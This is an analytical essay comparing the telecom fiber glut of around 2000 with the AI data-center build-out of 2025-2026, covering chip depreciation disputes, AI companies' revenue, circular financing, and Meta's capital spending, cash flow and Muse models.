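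WorldCom's accounting fraud was separate from overbuilding, and Beresford and colleagues say that it did not involve the network or its engineering. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *WorldCom*, the company's finance chief, Scott Sullivan, tried to justify the false entries by arguing that WorldCom was paying for excess capacity it would need later. Sidak (2003) also treats WorldCom's false traffic reports and its false accounts as different harms to the industry, since the traffic reports encouraged other companies to overinvest. *Communications of the ACM* counts more than 60 telecom bankruptcies, far too many for one company's bookkeeping to explain.

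### How much of the building was excessive

Hogendorn (2004), in *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, disputes that carriers dug too many routes. He noticed that many carriers advertised routes they did not own. They had swapped or bought the right to use a rival's conduit or dark fiber, typically for 20 years. If two carriers build 10,000 miles each and swap access, each can advertise 20,000 miles, so the industry appears to have 40,000 miles when only 20,000 exist.

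Between 1996 and 2001, the route miles reported by national carriers rose from 104,444 to 396,125, while the miles they owned rose much less, from 100,943 to 210,516. Counting shared routes, competition in 2001 was equivalent to that among about 15 equal-sized companies, compared with eight when counting only owned routes. Hogendorn concludes that carriers shared routes excessively but did not build too many. He also tested whether carriers expanded to claim territory before their rivals could, and found more signs of this in total miles than in owned miles.

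He contrasts railroads with carriers that only lease their routes. A bankrupt railroad's track has no other use, so the railroad keeps operating with less debt and keeps competing, whereas a carrier that leases can leave the market. EPIK, which belonged to a Florida railroad, shrank from 11,500 route miles to 1,244 in one year.

Hogendorn's distinction corrects the count of networks but does little to justify building them. By his own figures, industry revenue per owned mile fell by a third between 1990 and 2001. Route miles also don't account for the number of fiber strands in each trench or colors of light on each strand, where most of the excess capacity lay.

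### Who bought the networks and how long they took to fill

Zuckerberg's remark about buying distressed assets fits this episode well. ST Telemedia, a Singapore company, bought 61.5% of Global Crossing for $250 million in 2003, which valued Global Crossing at about $400 million. Global Crossing had listed $22.4 billion of assets in its bankruptcy filing, though book values are only a rough guide to what the network had cost to build. WorldCom shed about $35 billion of debt, kept $5.7 billion, and emerged from bankruptcy as MCI, according to *MCI emerges from Chapter 11*. Verizon bought MCI in 2006.

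Level 3 was the most persistent buyer, although it had overbuilt as badly as anyone. In 2002, after its shares had lost more than 95% of their value, a group led by Warren Buffett invested $500 million in the company, giving it money to buy weaker rivals. It acquired WilTel, the former Williams network, in December 2005 and Global Crossing in 2011.

Odlyzko's figures give a rough estimate of how long the capacity would take to fill. If supply and demand were in balance at the end of 1997, supply was 500/4, or 125, times demand four years later. If demand doubled every year, it would take seven years to catch up. But growth slowed. *Light at End of Fiber Slump* (2006) reported that transatlantic traffic had risen by about 40% in the previous year, and at that rate demand would take 14 years. Both estimates assume the best equipment on every strand, which no carrier would install without customers,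 so prices could recover much sooner. The same article quoted a buyer who had heard that prices were already rising.

Much of the fiber installed around 2000 probably never carried data. By the time carriers needed more capacity, better fiber was available, and some carriers pulled it through the empty conduits. The trenches kept their value longer than the fiber did, and AI chips have a much shorter useful life than either. The Fiber Broadband Association, an industry group, now estimates that the United States may need to nearly double its fiber route miles by 2029 to serve AI and data centers.

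### Whether the glut made later services possible

Companies laid long-distance fiber during the boom but mostly did not connect homes. The Seattle Times reported that dark cable often lay just yards from the homes and businesses it was supposed to serve, because companies had run out of money. In the six most competitive US cities, bandwidth within the city was only half the long-haul bandwidth passing through it, according to Light Reading's *Metro fiber glut smaller than oversupply in long-haul transport* (2002). These missing connections weaken a popular defense of the boom, that its cheap fiber gave the world online video. Long-distance capacity was still cheap when YouTube started in 2005 and Netflix began streaming in 2007, but video also has to travel the last mile to the viewer's home.

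Pew Research Center surveys found that 3% of American adults had broadband at home in 2000 and 47% in early 2007. Telephone and cable companies supplied most of these connections by upgrading their existing wires. Shane Greenstein's history *How the Internet Became Commercial* (2015) likewise gives much of the credit for the commercial internet to many scattered firms that experimented with new services, often over existing telephone lines.

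The glut helped the video companies by lowering one of their costs. Some of that saving would have come anyway, because better equipment multiplied capacity far more than new cable did. There is little support for the stronger claim that online video would not have existed without the bubble.

### Perez's theory of crashes

The economist Carlota Perez argues more generally that such booms are productive. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), she divides each technological revolution since the 1770s into two periods. During installation, investors chasing quick gains fund new industries and infrastructure well ahead of demand, until a crash ends the boom. Governments then regulate finance more tightly, and control passes to people who run businesses for the long term. During deployment, the technology spreads through the whole economy.

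Part of this rests on sound economics. A telephone is of little use to its first owner and becomes more valuable as other people get one. Early investors therefore earn less than society gains and will tend to invest too little, a shortfall that a mania can make up.

It is much harder to show that the crash is necessary. Perez has only five revolutions, and she chose them because their technologies became important. A fair test would also include technologies that spread without a crash and crashes that left nothing useful behind. Mobile phones may have spread without a crash. By Coffman and Odlyzko's figures, the United States had 200,000 mobile subscribers in 1985 and 97 million in 2000, and Odlyzko described the wireless business as booming when long-distance carriers were in decline and the industry's suppliers had crashed. Perez could reply that mobile phones belong to the same information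 revolution as the internet and share its crash. But if one crash can count for every technology of its time, it is hard to see what evidence would refute her theory.

The telecom crash was not clearly useful. It let buyers acquire long-distance networks cheaply, but Dreazen wrote in 2002 that new fiber companies now found it virtually impossible to raise money, however good their technology or business plans. Long-distance capacity was already plentiful by then, but local connections were still missing, and building them required funding.

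## The AI build-out and Meta's results so far

Analysts expect technology companies to spend $790 billion on infrastructure in 2026, almost double the $404 billion of 2025, and $1.2 trillion in 2027. Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, reports these consensus figures from Visible Alpha, a research service of S&P Global. The 2026 total is about 2.5% of US GDP of a little over $30 trillion, though companies spend some of the money abroad. The AI build-out is therefore smaller relative to the economy than British railway investment, which peaked at 7.3% of GDP. But it is growing about as fast, since railway investment a little more than tripled between 1845 and 1847 and AI spending is forecast to nearly triple between 2025 and 2027.

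People who call the AI build-out a bubble argue that the chips wear out too quickly, that customers may never pay enough, and that too much of the money is borrowed.

### How long the equipment lasts

Two idle years use up 40% of the life of a chip that lasts five years, but only 8% of the life of a building or power link that lasts 25. If a company spends $60 billion on chips and $40 billion on buildings and power, and everything stands idle for two years, it wastes $24 billion of chips and $3.2 billion of the rest. With this assumed split, chips account for almost 90% of the loss from building too early.

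Meta plans around this difference. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), finance chief Susan Li said that for 2028 and beyond, the company was building data centers and networks now and would decide on servers later. For 2026 and 2027, however, Meta wants as much capacity as it can get, so it has to buy chips now.

Companies also disagree with their critics about how long a chip lasts. Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued in November 2025 that the big technology companies were overstating their profits by depreciating chips too slowly. Nvidia releases better chips every year or so, and Burry thought two or three years was a more realistic life than the five or six that companies assumed. He estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and that Meta's 2028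 earnings would be overstated by about 21%.

A company that buys $100 billion of chips records a yearly depreciation charge of $18.2 billion if it spreads the cost over five and a half years, or $33.3 billion if it spreads it over three. If the chips last only three years, a company using the longer schedule overstates its profit by $15.2 billion in each of those years, and then has to write off chips that no longer earn anything. While purchases double every year, the charge stays low relative to the spending, which hides the problem.

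Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because they use them for that long, and that chips it launched in 2020 were still heavily used and profitable. Burry answered that a chip can be in use without earning much. In January 2025 Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years, which cut that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion, while Amazon shortened the life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI was advancing quickly.

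Rental prices are better evidence of how fast chips lose value than accounting policies are, and so far they support the companies' position. Zuckerberg said in July 2026 that other firms were offering Meta more for its compute than Meta had paid. Such offers would be unlikely if chips lost a third of their value each year, unless the buyers were actually paying for the scarce building and power connection. The dispute doesn't affect free cash flow, the cash from operations left after capital expenditure, because that measure deducts the whole cost of a chip when the company pays for it.

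Amazon founder Jeff Bezos defended the boom on other grounds at Italian Tech Week in October 2025. He called it an "industrial bubble", in which investors fund good and bad ideas alike but society keeps the inventions. His example was biotechnology in the 1990s, when many companies failed but some of their drugs saved lives. AI is similar in one respect, because training methods, like drug formulas, don't wear out. Chips bought in 2026 may be scrap by 2032 while people still use what researchers learned on them. But rivals can learn the same methods, whereas a drug company gets a patent. Bezos's argument is about the benefit to society, and it gives the shareholders who paid for the chips little reason to expect a return.

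### Whether customers will pay

AI has paying customers on a scale that few people expected a year ago. The AI developer Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). Anthropic nearly covered its costs, with an operating loss of $567 million that it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

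Its quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. If sustained for a year, the first rate would multiply revenue about 35 times and the second less than five times. A fivefold increase is still very large, but a company that had ordered data centers for the faster rate would be repeating the fiber carriers' mistake about internet traffic.

OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing", and two months is a short time to judge growth by. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) puts the company's third-quarter operating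 loss at $10.9 billion, so its revenue covered about half of its costs.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic counts sales through partners in full. Axios explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026) that an earlier estimate of $70 billion for OpenAI had used the same method. By that method, the two companies had about the same revenue in the autumn. Some of OpenAI's customers may have moved to Anthropic, in which case total demand was growing faster than OpenAI's figures suggest.

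Assuming the same mix of chips and buildings as before, every $100 billion of equipment costs $13.6 billion a year in depreciation. The $2.4 trillion that companies are expected to spend from 2025 through 2027 would therefore cost about $325 billion a year. At their third-quarter rate, Anthropic and OpenAI together take in about $108 billion a year. This comparison leaves out the equipment's value to Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta in their own products, but it also leaves out electricity, staff and any return for investors. For the build-out to pay off, revenue probably has to grow several times over before the chips wear out. That is quite possible, given that Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year.

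### Who supplies the money

The large technology companies began the build-out with their own profits, unlike the American railroads, which relied on bonds. They now draw on many other sources of money, some of which do not appear as debt on their balance sheets.

In October 2025, for example, Meta formed a venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl for its Hyperion data center in Louisiana. The funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. The venture pays for construction, expected to cost about $27 billion, and Meta rents the site on leases that initially run for four years. Meta can leave early if it no longer needs the space, but it has guaranteed the investors part of the site's value in that case. The arrangement therefore moves some of the risk to the investors, but some of it returns to Meta if AI demand disappoints. In July 2026 Meta announced another venture,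 with BlackRock, for a data center in El Paso, Texas, that will draw one gigawatt, about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces.

Meta also had $182.9 billion in infrastructure commitments at the end of March, according to a company filing cited by Сизов (2026) in *Meta прагне перетворити надлишкові потужності штучного інтелекту на гроші*. Meta agreed in the spring to buy $27 billion of computing capacity from the cloud company Nebius over five years, according to 郑 (2026) in *Meta拟出售云算力，引发AI算力过剩担忧*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. It also added about $21 billion to an earlier $14.2 billion agreement with CoreWeave, a rival of Nebius.

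Suppliers are helping to pay for their own sales. When the chipmaker AMD agreed to supply Meta with six gigawatts of capacity, it also gave Meta warrants, which are rights to buy AMD shares at a set price. If the order raises AMD's share price, Meta gets some of its money back through the warrants. If AI shares fell, Meta would lose this subsidy just as it was reconsidering the purchase. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic and also rent computing to it, so some of the money they invest returns to them as revenue.

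Circular financing is harmless as long as the customer at the end has customers of its own, and Anthropic does. But Anthropic disclosed in its securities filing about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If revenue quadrupled, the commitments would equal a little over three years of revenue. Until then, they resemble the unpaid part of a British railway share, because the companies that build data centers for Anthropic are counting on money that nobody has yet earned.

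### Meta's bet before it had a model

Meta made its largest commitment before anyone knew whether its new models would work. Zuckerberg and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, described the decision to Stripe cofounder John Collison in October 2026 on the podcast Cheeky Pint (*Muse Wonder*, 2026). Zuckerberg recalled that at the end of 2025 he was about to write a check for "$100 billion, $200 billion" without having seen the models, and he asked Wang whether he was sure it would work.

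Li was worried too, by Wang's account, quoted in Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*. He said she took him aside several times at an executive gathering in Hawaii to tell him that the model had to be good, and that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Two months earlier, Zuckerberg had told investors that Meta could grow into any excess capacity. If Wang remembers correctly, Li, who was in charge of Meta's finances, did not find that fallback very reassuring. But Wang and Zuckerberg were telling the story to celebrate a launch, which gave them a reason to emphasize the risk over the fallback.

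Meta had reason for doubt because heavy spending had already failed once, when its Llama 4 model got a lukewarm reception in April 2025. Zuckerberg called Wang, who followed up with a long memo arguing that a lab needs few people but very good ones. Meta then hired Wang and rebuilt the team from scratch. A Meta insider told Big Technology that the disappointment turned AI from one of the company's many bets into the basis for all of them, and that Zuckerberg made sure the researchers got compute and talent.

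The new lab released the model Muse Spark in 2026, then a personal agent called Muse in September and Muse Wonder in October. Meta calls Muse Wonder its first frontier model, meaning one that competes with the best. Compute alone did not decide Meta's position, because the company had plenty of it when it fell behind and caught up after changing the people. It is hard to say how much the people mattered, because capital expenditure nearly doubled over the same period. Muse Wonder also does not show that the $100 billion to $200 billion was well spent, since much of that money pays for capacity that was not ready in time to train it. One of Meta's Texas data centers, for instance, will not open until 2028.

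### What the spending has done to Meta's accounts

The table compares Meta's results for the third quarter of 2025, from Meta (2025), with those for the second and third quarters of 2026, from Meta (2026) and Gerut's report.

| Billions of dollars | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 51.2 | 60.8 | 64.6 |
| Operating income | 20.5 | 18.8 | 13.0 |
| Cash from operations | 30.0 | 31.9 | 32.8 |
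| Capital expenditure | 19.4 | 31.1 | 34.9 |
| Free cash flow | 10.6 | 0.8 | −2.1 |

The fall in operating income came mostly from a legal settlement rather than from AI. In August 2026 Meta settled with state attorneys general over teenagers' mental health, and it took a $9.9 billion charge for the settlement in the third quarter. Without the charge, operating income would have risen 11% to $22.9 billion. Other costs rose 36%, faster than revenue, so the operating margin would still have fallen from 40% to 35%. Infrastructure and AI researchers probably account for a good part of the increase in those costs.

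The settlement can explain little of this quarter's shortage of cash, because Meta will pay it over about ten years. The whole fall in free cash flow came from capital expenditure, which rose by $15.5 billion while cash from operations rose by $2.8 billion.

Free cash flow will probably be worse in the fourth quarter. Meta expects capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion for 2026 and had spent about $86 billion by the end of September, which leaves $49 billion to $59 billion for the last three months. If cash from operations stayed at its third-quarter level, free cash flow would be between minus $16 billion and minus $26 billion. Cash from operations should rise over the holiday season, since Meta forecasts revenue of $73 billion to $76 billion, but probably not enough to make free cash flow positive.

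Meta's long-term debt rose from $28.8 billion in September 2025 to $58.7 billion in December and $83.7 billion in June 2026. Its cash and marketable securities also doubled, to $90.3 billion, so it still had more cash than long-term debt, though the difference fell from $15.6 billion to $6.6 billion. It also stopped buying back its shares, on which it had spent $22.9 billion in the first half of 2025. So far, shareholders have paid for much of the build-out by giving up buybacks, and Meta is not close to the kind of trouble that ruined the fiber carriers. But leases, ventures and purchase commitments would add to its obligations. On the day of the October results, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. Meta plans to appeal, but a penalty of that size would use up more than a quarter of the cash it held in June.

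Meta has not yet deducted most of the equipment's cost from its profits. Depreciation was $6.4 billion in the second quarter, a fifth of capital expenditure. If the mix is the same as assumed before, $140 billion of purchases would add about $19 billion a year to depreciation, nearly a quarter of Meta's 2025 operating income.

### What Meta has earned from it

Meta's revenue grew 26% in the third quarter of 2026. Zuckerberg takes this as proof that the investments are paying off, and Meta has some evidence for this. It reported that new models had raised conversions from ads on Facebook by 15.7%. According to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026), advertisers who followed its AI assistant's recommendations spent 9% more than similar businesses that did not. But revenue had also grown 26% in the third quarter of 2025, before capital expenditure nearly doubled. Matching that rate a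 year later was still an achievement, because it took $13.4 billion of extra revenue instead of $10.7 billion. Meta has not said how much of the extra revenue came from AI, and nobody outside the company can tell how much would have come anyway.

Muse is the better test of the bet on personal superintelligence. Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set it up in its first six weeks. Zuckerberg estimated that about a quarter of them used it on a typical day. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of more than $200. Meta gave no revenue figure. If each of those 10 million people made one $200 purchase a month and Meta kept 5%, it would earn $1.2 billion a year, less than 1% of its 2026 capital expenditure. With a billion such users, it would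 earn $120 billion a year. Meta is one of the few companies that could reach so many people, but six weeks of data can't show whether they would buy that much.

Muse is also expensive to run. Zuckerberg told analysts in October that he aimed to make its use of compute ten times more efficient within a year, and hoped for large profits within several years, according to 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026). If he succeeds, margins will improve, but each user will need much less of the capacity Meta is building, so demand will have to grow even faster to keep the data centers busy. The same thing happened with fiber when better equipment multiplied the capacity of each strand.

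### Selling the spare compute

In May 2026 Zuckerberg told shareholders that selling compute was "definitely on the table". TechRadar reports that he meant if Meta ended up with a surplus. On July 1 Bloomberg reported that Meta was building a cloud business to sell its excess compute (carried by Advisor Perspectives, 2026). Meta's shares rose almost 9% that day. Shares in CoreWeave, which relies on Meta as a customer, fell 14%, and those of the memory-chip maker Micron fell more than 10%. Investors apparently thought the cloud business would bring Meta new income and reduce its suppliers' income.

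By the end of July, Zuckerberg was telling analysts that there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand" and that Meta was getting offers for its compute "at a significant premium over what we paid for it". When an analyst asked why, in that case, Meta was renting capacity from other companies, he replied that Meta had many valuable uses of its own for it. He thought it would be foolish to sell all the compute for a short-term profit, because selling AI services that run on it would earn a higher margin.

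Meta may have more compute than its own products can use while the industry as a whole has too little, which would explain why it can consider selling compute. This would not be overbuilding as long as buyers pay more for the compute than it cost Meta. Such prices distinguish 2026 from the fiber glut. However, Zuckerberg was describing offers, and Fortune (2026) noted that he treated the cloud business as something of a side quest. If Meta's own AI services really earn more than renting out compute, any capacity it rents out is capacity those services don't yet have enough users to fill.

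Elon Musk's SpaceX did this first, renting computing clusters to Anthropic and Google. Companies that built more capacity than their own customers yet need are renting it at a profit to companies with too few chips to meet demand. Railway and fiber owners could seldom do that after their booms. The arrangement works as long as the buyers can pay. Anthropic, one of the largest buyers, had an operating loss that came mainly from renting compute at short notice.
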